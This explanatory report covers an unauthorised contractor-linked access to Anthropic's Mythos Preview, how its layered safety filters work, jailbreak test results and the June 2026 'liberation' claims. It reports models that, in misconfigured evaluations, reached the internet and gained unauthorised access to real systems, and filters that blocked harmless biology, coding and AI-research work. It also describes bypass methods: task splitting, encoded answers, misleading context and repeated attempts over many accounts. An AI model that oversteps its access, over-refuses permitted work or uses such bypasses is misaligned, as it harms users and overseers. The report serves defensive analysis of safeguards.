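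O'Brien's version also conflicts with an earlier article in the same publication. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, wrote that a reporter, not Anthropic, had uncovered the breach. Hart's account fits better with Anthropic's statement that it was investigating a report. Anthropic probably closed the route soon after Bloomberg contacted it, if it had not done so already, but no first-hand source gives a date.

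Some accounts are even less reliable. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, dated the access to February, about two months before Anthropic announced the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* suggested that the breach may have exposed several of Anthropic's models, which is more than Anthropic has acknowledged.

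### An access failure

The access control failed when a contractor with permission to evaluate some Anthropic models reached one that was off limits, and other members of the group, who had no permission at all, used it too. Knowing where a model is doesn't help an outsider if the server correctly checks which models an account may use. Either that check was missing, or the vendor's account had permission for Mythos Preview and the contractor was able to use that permission improperly. It is unclear from public reports which of these happened.

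The Next Web blames the vendor's security as much as Anthropic's management of the model, arguing that the group exploited a gap between the two companies' controls. Hart puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic. He quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who called this an "entirely imaginable" kind of failure that the industry has dealt with for 20 years. The earlier leak was public before the launch, so Anthropic could have planned as if outsiders had the information. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) likewise describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known. Hart's argument is stronger because, even if the vendor was careless, Anthropic decided what the vendor's environment could reach.

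Olejnik also pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, which should have made intruders easy to spot when so few people had permission. Monitoring for dangerous content would have missed this group, because building simple websites looks harmless, but monitoring who was using the model had a better chance of catching them. If the vendor's work for Anthropic gave it no reason to use Mythos Preview, a single request from its environment should have raised an alarm on the first day. If the vendor was testing the model, a few extra requests could have passed for part of the job.

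Nothing in the reports shows that anyone bypassed a filter or the model's safety training. Developers want both to allow a request for a simple website. According to the source, the group never asked for an attack, so the episode is not evidence of how well either would have blocked one.

It isn't clear whether the filters were running. Developers sometimes switch them off so that testers can measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three separate incidents, which the company had reported in July, involving Claude models that it was deliberately running without cyber safeguards. A misconfiguration in an outside company's evaluation environment let the models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had searched its past evaluations for such cases after OpenAI disclosed a similar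 one.

Those incidents involved models getting out, unlike the April breach, in which outsiders gained access. They provide no direct evidence about the vendor environment that the Discord group used. But if that environment also lacked filters, the model's own training would have been the only safeguard against an intruder who wanted a working exploit.

### Did hostile states get in too?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get access, "it's already been breached by China". *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, asked why anyone should not assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had access as well.

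The reasoning is that intelligence agencies have more money, skill and patience than hobbyists, so they could have done whatever the hobbyists did. That is a good reason to think a state could have reached the model, but it doesn't establish Lindner's claim that one did. The Discord group depended on a member who already had a contractor's access. A state would have needed to recruit such a person, steal a login or find another way in, all of which states can do. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that many kinds of actor would want a model like this, some of them very well funded. Neither she nor Lindner pointed to an actual intrusion.

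The absence of a known intrusion by a state is weak evidence that none happened. Anthropic seems to have learned about a group of hobbyists from a journalist, two weeks late, and professional spies would presumably take more care to stay hidden. The incident should raise estimates of the chance that a state had access, though how much is a matter of judgement. Usage logs would be better evidence, but Anthropic has not published any.

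In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, citing one unnamed person. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the export limits with the company. O'Brien noted that a public post about the limits by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, did not mention China either. None of these accounts connects the suspicion to the Discord group, so they don't support Lindner's claim.

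Daring Fireball also argued that the incident discredits Anthropic either way. If Mythos is as dangerous as the company says, letting hobbyists in was a colossal mistake, and if the breach was no big deal, the company had exaggerated the danger. But a breach of a dangerous model can end harmlessly if the people involved only want to build websites. Hüsch's view that Anthropic was "a bit lucky" fits what is known. The outcome is some evidence of this group's intentions, but very little evidence of what the model could do for someone else.

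### The limits of a restricted release

Another of Lindner's arguments holds up better. The partner companies are large, and he thought thousands of their employees probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. "The more they add to this elite group", he said, the likelier it became that the wrong person would get in.

The risk of an outsider getting in rises quickly with the number of people who have access. Suppose each of *n* people has the same small chance *p* of letting an outsider in over some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, this is about 4% for 40 people, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Better security lowers *p*, but halving *p* for 1,000 people still leaves a 39% chance.

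In reality, the chances aren't independent. One badly configured system can expose every account at a company, and a leak from one company can help someone get into another. In this case, the leaked information came from a startup that works with several leading AI developers, while the contractor's access came from a different company. Adding an organisation therefore adds its employees, its systems, its suppliers and whatever those suppliers know about other firms.

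The published partner list also omits some of the people who had access. The contractor had access through work evaluating Anthropic's models, not through a job at a Glasswing partner. A developer that wants outside help testing a model before release has to let outsiders use it, so a shorter partner list would not have prevented this kind of access. The public also could not work out how many people had access. Tech Brew (2026) noted that there was no complete public list of the organisations with access, and that the White House was reportedly working on a version for government agencies.

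Some important defenders also lacked access. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, did not have Mythos Preview in April, when the Discord group reportedly did. Leaving CISA out worked against the aim of the release.

The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations to the US government for approval and later added 50 more without promptly telling officials. While checking the additions, the White House reportedly found SKT, a South Korean company with suspected links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites a WIRED report that the White House had ordered an end to SKT's access.

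SKT was an approved partner, so its own use of the model was not an access breach. The dispute was over whether Anthropic should have approved SKT.

The Next Web judged that the Discord group's access undermined the purpose of the restricted release but did not entirely defeat it. That seems right, because the release was meant to buy time and defenders did use some of it. On the day Bloomberg published its story, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. A few hobbyists building websites did not undo that work, though an attacker with the same access could have looked for unfixed flaws.

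The damage was also easier to contain because the group used the model remotely and, as far as anyone has reported, never obtained its weights. Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the route it used.

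## Why can safety filters be bypassed, and how well do they hold?

The outsiders who used Mythos Preview relied on a contractor's access, which few people have. Opening an account for Fable 5 is much easier, but a customer who wants help with an attack then has to get the request past a safety filter. A filter scores each request or exchange by how dangerous it appears and blocks everything that scores above a threshold set by the developer.

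The scores a filter gives to harmful and harmless requests overlap. A student and a criminal can ask about the same software flaw in the same words, and no threshold can separate their requests. If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Raising it has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a filter whose scores overlap less.

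### The safety margin and its cost

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 flags are mistakes. This happens even though the filter rarely errs, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

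One harmful request still gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold enough to catch it and the rate of wrong flags rises to 3%, the filter will block 29,997 harmless requests, about 20,000 more than before. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the one request could do and how badly each wrong flag affects the user. Fallback makes a wrong flag less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of none.

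Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that its filters miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these extra blocked requests as a safety margin, which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says the margin includes a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, a category that includes scanning public systems.

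The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. A technique that lowers scores only slightly will let through requests that were just above the threshold, and those are probably harmless. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including one that Amazon researchers found, as weak in this way. The margin gives much less protection against a technique that completely hides the subject of a request, because the score can drop from the top of the scale to the bottom.

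Developers also have to decide what counts as dangerous, and for finding software flaws, Anthropic's answer depends on what other companies' models can do. It wants Fable to help find flaws that other widely available models can find, since defenders benefit from fixing them, but it wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable could find. What the filter should block therefore changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The filter also has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, so it will sometimes block too much and sometimes too little.

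### Weaknesses that bypasses exploit

Anthropic writes plain-language rules about what to allow and block, which it calls a constitution, and trains its filters on synthetic examples generated from those rules. A filter trained this way can fail on requests unlike any of the examples.

The filter is usually a smaller AI system than the model it protects, so the model may understand disguised wording that the filter does not. An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, reports that testers did this successfully against filters that read the answer without the request.

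Some attackers split a task into parts that look harmless and have the model put them together. A filter that scores each part separately flags none of them. Checking the whole conversation helps if it contains all the parts. If the attacker spreads them over several conversations or accounts, the developer has to rely on its logs.

Misleading context is harder to deal with because a legitimate user, such as the penetration tester, might send exactly the same request. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the company expects sophisticated attackers to present dangerous work as ordinary research. For the most dangerous cyber requests, Anthropic disregards the stated purpose. Its filters are meant to block data theft and the evasion of security software, even though defenders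 regularly simulate both.

A jailbreak can get past the filter but make the model's answers less useful. When Anthropic tested some jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied by technique, which Anthropic considered worrying because attackers could look for techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

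### Repeated attempts

If each attempt to bypass a filter independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A filter that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

Access control can limit the number of attempts. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance of success falls to 4.9%. But an attacker with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63%. One proxy network that Anthropic found had more than 20,000 accounts. An ID check that raises the price of a new account therefore makes the filter harder to defeat.

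False flags limit how strict a ban rule can be. A programmer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month through a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them will get about ten flags a month, so a rule that bans users after five flags would ban them within weeks. If the filter wrongly flags only 0.05%, the same programmer gets about one flag every two months, and the developer can treat several flags in a week as a real warning of misuse.

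Real attempts are not independent, because a filter tends to give similar requests similar scores. An attacker who resends a blocked request with small changes will probably fail again. In the extreme case, 1% of requests always pass and the rest never do, so an attacker who sends the same request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. On the other hand, attackers can learn from each failure, so their chance of success over 100 attempts may be higher than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. The developer can also learn, by recognising that 20 accounts belong to one person and banning them together.

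In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Claude models with an automated attacker that could refine its wording in up to three steps. Against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, just over half of the successes came at the first step, and the third added much less. This suggests that some requests get through easily while others resist most rewording, at least by an automated attacker limited to a few steps. A patient human expert might do better on the resistant ones.

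The calculation also treats a single success as enough. But breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and the filter can inspect each one. If it has a 10% chance of flagging each step, the chance that 50 steps all pass is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because the same jailbreak can work at many steps, so the attacker doesn't need a new one each time.

### Constitutional classifiers

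Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers in early 2025, mainly to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited outsiders to break the system through a bug bounty, and they found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

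That version scored requests and answers separately, which left it open to attacks that hide the connection between them. For example, an answer written in code words may look harmless unless it is read with the request that explains them. Anthropic therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it required 50% more computing power.

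To reduce computation, Anthropic added a first filter that uses little compute and passes only the exchanges it flags to the more compute-intensive filter. Fable 5's cyber filter uses the same arrangement. If the first filter flagged 1% of the million requests in the earlier example, the second would have to read about 10,000 exchanges. The second filter never checks a harmful exchange that the first one misses, so the first filter's threshold for flagging should be low. A low threshold is acceptable because a wrong flag at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user.

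The first stage of the version Anthropic now uses is the probe on the model's activations described earlier. The model already computes these activations, so reading them adds almost no computation. Anthropic also found that activations are harder for attackers to manipulate than text, and that the probe and the separate classifier catch different attacks.

The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the 2025 version did. At that rate, a filter that still caught 99 of the 100 harmful requests in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones, so about one in six of its flags would be correct.

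Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system, and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is a strong result, but it counts serious vulnerabilities, so it can't be compared directly with the first version's 4.4%, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded.

Attack methods improved too. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks. AISI said the technique works against the best-defended systems. Automation matters because few people have the skill to search for a universal jailbreak by hand.

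### Tests of Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic checked whether the new filters worked when nobody was trying to evade them. It ran the model on hacking tasks with fallback turned off, and the filters prevented any progress. This shows that the filters detect hacking requests, which they must do before resistance to jailbreaks is useful.

An outside partner then sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that the partner rated these safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. The test is better evidence about casual misuse than about determined attackers, because a developer can train its filters on public techniques and a single request gives the attacker no chance to adapt.

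Anthropic also tested a more persistent opponent, an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task. When the filter blocked it, the attacker could go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks, which implies that some jailbreaks succeeded on the simple ones.

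The company's external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If the participants were typical of future attackers and found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, zero finds in 1,000 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one per 330 hours. A well-funded group could spend 330 hours in a few weeks, so even under these assumptions, the result doesn't show that such a group couldn't find a universal jailbreak.

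AISI's experience suggests that the participants were not typical of the best attackers. In a brief initial test, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks, although it had not completed one when Anthropic published the results. Other organisations that Anthropic hired had failed to find one. AISI apparently achieved as much in an hour as the average participant did in many, so hours alone are a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has tested a filter.

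The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's safeguards, both the original filters and the ones Anthropic added before restoring the model in July. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic thinks no developer can rule out universal jailbreaks. It says it aims to make finding them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop attackers before the jailbreaks are used at scale.

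### Universal jailbreaks of other models

AISI has found universal jailbreaks faster in other models. Its first report on AI trends, published in December 2025, said that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies described a similar rise for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

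Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, because more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't count on the next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

AISI took six hours to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

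OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, for an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, takes these details from OpenAI's system card. It adds that the jailbreaks worked on long hacking tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on hacking benchmarks. That would make them more dangerous than the jailbreaks Anthropic saw that reduced a model's abilities. OpenAI said it had reproduced and countered the specific attacks before release.

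Fixing a reported jailbreak doesn't necessarily remove the weakness behind it, and AISI's success in every round suggests there were more jailbreaks to find. But AISI works with the developers' cooperation, so it presumably didn't lose its accounts after a few failed attempts. A criminal would have to keep finding new accounts during the hours of searching, and might be noticed.

These results weakly suggest that Fable 5's filters are harder to bypass than those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI had little time to test Fable 5, and "progress towards" a universal jailbreak could mean that AISI was a day or a month from finding one.

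### An independent comparison

Franco's study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is larger than these tests and did not depend on a developer's own figures. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, crime, cybersecurity and child safety. An attacking model, modified so that it would not refuse, reworded the requests, and a scoring model picked out apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed those answers, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four classified the answer as harmful.

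| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording of one request | 7.66% | 4.70% (incomplete) | Not tested |
| Search over many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, which is consistent with Fable 5 blocking all 30 public techniques it was tested against. Misleading context and repeated attempts were far more effective. Surprisingly, a single persuasive rewording worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, as on Fable 5. Persuasion and search were the only two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models, and their average success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

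Part of this difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. A stronger attacker should have done better in every category, but Fable 5.1 was more resistant than Fable 5 to searches for child-safety violations. The regression is probably real, but measuring it would require a rerun with the same attacker.

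Most of these successes were probably failures of safety training, not filter bypasses. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often in psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Anthropic's cyber filters are not designed to cover fraud or scams that don't involve hacking. In cybersecurity, where the filters do apply, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1, compared with 9.24% on Opus 4.8. Franco notes that the study did not model production safeguards such as output filters, which would lower the success rates further.

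Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among attempts that got such a reply, searching over many rewordings succeeded about as often on Fable 5 (9.7%) as on Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage. But a model that has learned to refuse normally writes a refusal, so many of the empty replies may have been filter blocks. If so, the filters account for much of Fable 5's greater resistance to this kind of attack.

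The answers were also hard to judge. In a small manual check of answers that all five judges had called harmful, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the attacker what they wanted. A reviewer who read only the first lines would have counted these as refusals. Nobody has checked the judges' decisions by hand on a large scale.

Resistance can fall from one version to the next, so none of these figures shows how well the current models hold up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Tests of Fable 5 and 5.1 can't confirm that, and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 may not apply to OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

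### The universal claim of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal method that works on all major models. The claim remains unconfirmed.

The importance of the July claim depends on what "works" means. A method that overcomes a model's trained refusals may still fail against a separate filter. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had dismissed Pliny's June claim about Fable 5 on this ground. To confirm the July claim, independent testers would have to run the same method on each company's public model, with the filters on, and get useful answers to a wide range of dangerous requests.

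AISI had found ways past every system it tested by the end of 2025, so a claim to have broken many models is believable. It is less likely that a single method works on all of them, because in Franco's study the same kind of persuasion had very different success rates on three models from one company, and models from different companies probably vary more.

Five weeks after Pliny's claim, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model. This is weak evidence against the claim. "Critical" is the highest level on Anthropic's severity scale, so the statement doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks, and the company can't assess a method it hasn't seen.

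### Harmless requests that the filters block

Researchers complained about the filters as soon as Fable 5 came out. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the model the best available but said it passed a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to Opus 4.8. AI researchers objected to the hidden limits on their own field, which Anthropic had estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologized, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the filters to new threats.

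The complaints changed in July, when Fable 5 returned from its suspension and users said it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that outside testing soon traced this to a filter that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5's weights were unchanged. Anthropic had just added a filter to stop the technique that Amazon reported. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

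The September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have the same weights, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much safeguards reduce performance on harmless tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests practical work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Fallback can also weaken security. In Anthropic's own attack tests, paddo reports, every successful attack was on the weaker model that had taken over from Fable 5.1.

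Averages such as the launch figure of under 5% of sessions understate the problem for the people most affected, because a biologist could run into the filters all day while a mathematician might never encounter them. The January system's 0.05% refusal rate is no guide to Fable 5 either, because Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects.

Anthropic replies that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the majority who never ask about biology. In August it rewrote the biology filter's constitution with advice from outside experts, listed harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students, doctors and people asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Professional biologists gained less because their dual-use requests still triggered fallback.

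Anthropic widened the cyber safety margin again for Fable 5.1, which has stronger cyber abilities, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because, in the system card, Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the filter wasn't meant to block it. Harmless requests inside the margin don't count, since Anthropic means to block them. When it first explained the margin, Anthropic used the term for any harmless request that the filter blocked. False positives can therefore fall under the newer definition without researchers getting more of their harmless requests answered.

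## How do developers tell which safeguard failed?

Whether a blocked request counts as a mistake depends on what the developer meant to block. The same goes for an answer that gets through, which is a failure only if some safeguard should have prevented it. When a worrying answer turns up in a complaint, a news story or a screenshot, the developer has to work out which safeguard that was. On Fable 5 there are four candidates, since Anthropic lists access controls, filters, safety training and later monitoring as separate layers. Five questions narrow them down:

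- Did this person have the right to use this version of the model?
- Did the filters inspect the exchange, and what did they decide?
- Which model wrote the answer?
- Should that model's training have made it refuse?
- Which repair would have prevented the outcome?

### Where the answers come from

Account records show whether a login had permission to use a model, but not who was using it. An investigator also looks for signs that someone else is using the account, such as a new location or a different kind of work. It makes sense to check this before examining the content, because an access breach may involve no harmful content. If Anthropic had responded to the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview by retraining a filter, the next contractor could still have reached the model.

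A filter's decision is easiest to identify on Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a filter blocks a request, the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, usually with a category such as cyber or biology. Only a filter's block triggers fallback. The model writes a trained refusal as an ordinary answer. So if a model declines in words and then complies when the user insists, either the filters were off or they let the exchange through.

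The developer judges whether the training failed by comparing the request with the rules it trained the model to follow. A model that explains in general terms how a famous attack worked has probably not broken any of them, even if the user boasts about extracting the explanation. The developer also can't judge an answer by its opening alone, since some of the harmful answers in Franco's study began with a refusal.

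Developers can test a suspected cause by replaying the exchange with one safeguard switched off. Switching off the filter, for example, shows whether the model's training is enough to make it refuse or whether only the filter was blocking the request. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single replay proves little. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its cyber filter across a whole set of requests. OpenAI's figures imply that the filter stopped only about a quarter of what the training let through.

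Often more than one repair would have prevented a harmful answer. If a model gives one while its filter is running, both the filter and the model's training have failed, and fixing either would have been enough. Developers then choose based on what else each repair would prevent and what its drawbacks are. For example, a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests, while retraining the model may take longer.

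### Pliny's claim of June 2026

Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have combined several AI agents to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer puts ahead of every conversation.

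The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on helping with cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, and gave several reasons that address different questions.

Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its conversational refusals, and called this a well-known limitation of nearly all large language models. If the model was right to refuse, Anthropic's statement amounts to admitting a safety-training failure, even if a common one. Little was lost, however, if the model gave in on something harmless that it had refused.

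Anthropic also said that its strongest protections are independent filters, which keep running after the model's trained refusals fail. This is generally true, and it is a good reason not to treat every failed refusal as a disaster. But Fable 5 can't answer a request that a filter blocks, so the filters must have let through any answer in the screenshots that Fable 5 itself wrote. The question is whether they should have blocked it.

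If Fable 5 wrote an answer about psychological manipulation, probably no filter failed, because none of the filters that Anthropic described at launch covers that subject. For cybersecurity, it depends on how detailed the answer is. Anthropic intends its cyber filter to allow high-level descriptions of attacks and anything commonly taught in schools, but not working exploits. At launch, Anthropic was blocking most chemistry requests on Fable 5, including harmless ones, so if the model wrote a substantial chemistry answer, the filter probably missed something that Anthropic wanted it to catch.

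Anthropic also examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, which might account for the chemistry. If Opus 4.8 wrote them after a fallback, Fable 5's filter had worked. SecurityWeek's article doesn't identify those outputs or the model that wrote them.

According to Anthropic, the rest was general information from public sources that offered no meaningful help in causing real harm. This claim is about uplift and does not show which safeguard failed. It is the easiest part of the reply for outsiders to check, since a chemist or security researcher can compare a screenshot with a textbook without seeing any logs. The comparison needs care, because a model can save an attacker time by selecting and ordering public facts.

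Anthropic reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce dangerous content. This is mildly reassuring, but a jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past a filter may also go undetected in the review.

The supposed system prompt is irrelevant to the dispute. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them.

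Based on the public evidence, Pliny probably got past some of Fable 5's trained refusals. Nobody has shown that Pliny defeated the filters on a request that mattered, so Schneier's statement goes beyond the evidence. Access was never in dispute, because Fable 5 was on general sale.

### How fallback hides the author of an answer

With fallback, a conversation with Fable 5 can contain answers written by another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users of its current apps see a notice when the switch happens and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so if a message near the start is flagged, Opus may write every answer after it. If a screenshot crops out the notice and label, someone who sees it later can't tell which model wrote the answer.

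The user may not know what caused the switch either. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material remembered from earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

On the API, the full response records which model answered, and a marker normally shows where one model took over from another. But after a conversation has switched to a second model, Anthropic may send later requests in it straight to that model for about an hour. Those responses still name the model but carry no marker, because no filter blocked anything on that turn. If a filter interrupts an answer while it is streaming, the second model continues from the text already written, so the finished answer contains text from both models.

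Developers can recover all of this from the complete record, but not from the text alone. Pliny reported using several agents, a setup where a program usually passes text from one agent to the next. If the program keeps only the text, it discards the information about which model wrote it. That could explain why Pliny credited Fable 5 with another model's answers, though no one has confirmed it.

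Professional testers had the same trouble in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had done. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The testers found a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8.

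The difference can be much larger in subjects that the filters cover. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The score was 93.18% with fallback on and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions in Fable 5's test. A jailbreaker who doesn't check which model answered can likewise mistake a dangerous answer from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5.

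A model evaluation tool maintained by UK AISI now lets testers choose whether to pass a declined request to other models, and which ones. If every model on the list declines, the tool records that a filter stopped the answer.

In launch week, users could not tell, even from their full records, that answers about frontier AI development were being weakened, because Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers itself. Willison welcomed the end of the hidden weakening, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

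### What Anthropic means by a jailbreak

Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" in at least two ways that June. In its reply about Pliny, it said a true jailbreak had to both bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous, such as developing a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* used the word more loosely. It described non-universal jailbreaks that draw out "some cyber information in specific circumstances", and said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to them.

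By 30 June, Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak no longer required any harm. It covered techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and the company treated "bypass" as a synonym. Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three kinds: minor ones unblock requests that are very unlikely to be harmful, narrow harmful ones unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. It classified every reported bypass of Fable 5 as a minor jailbreak.

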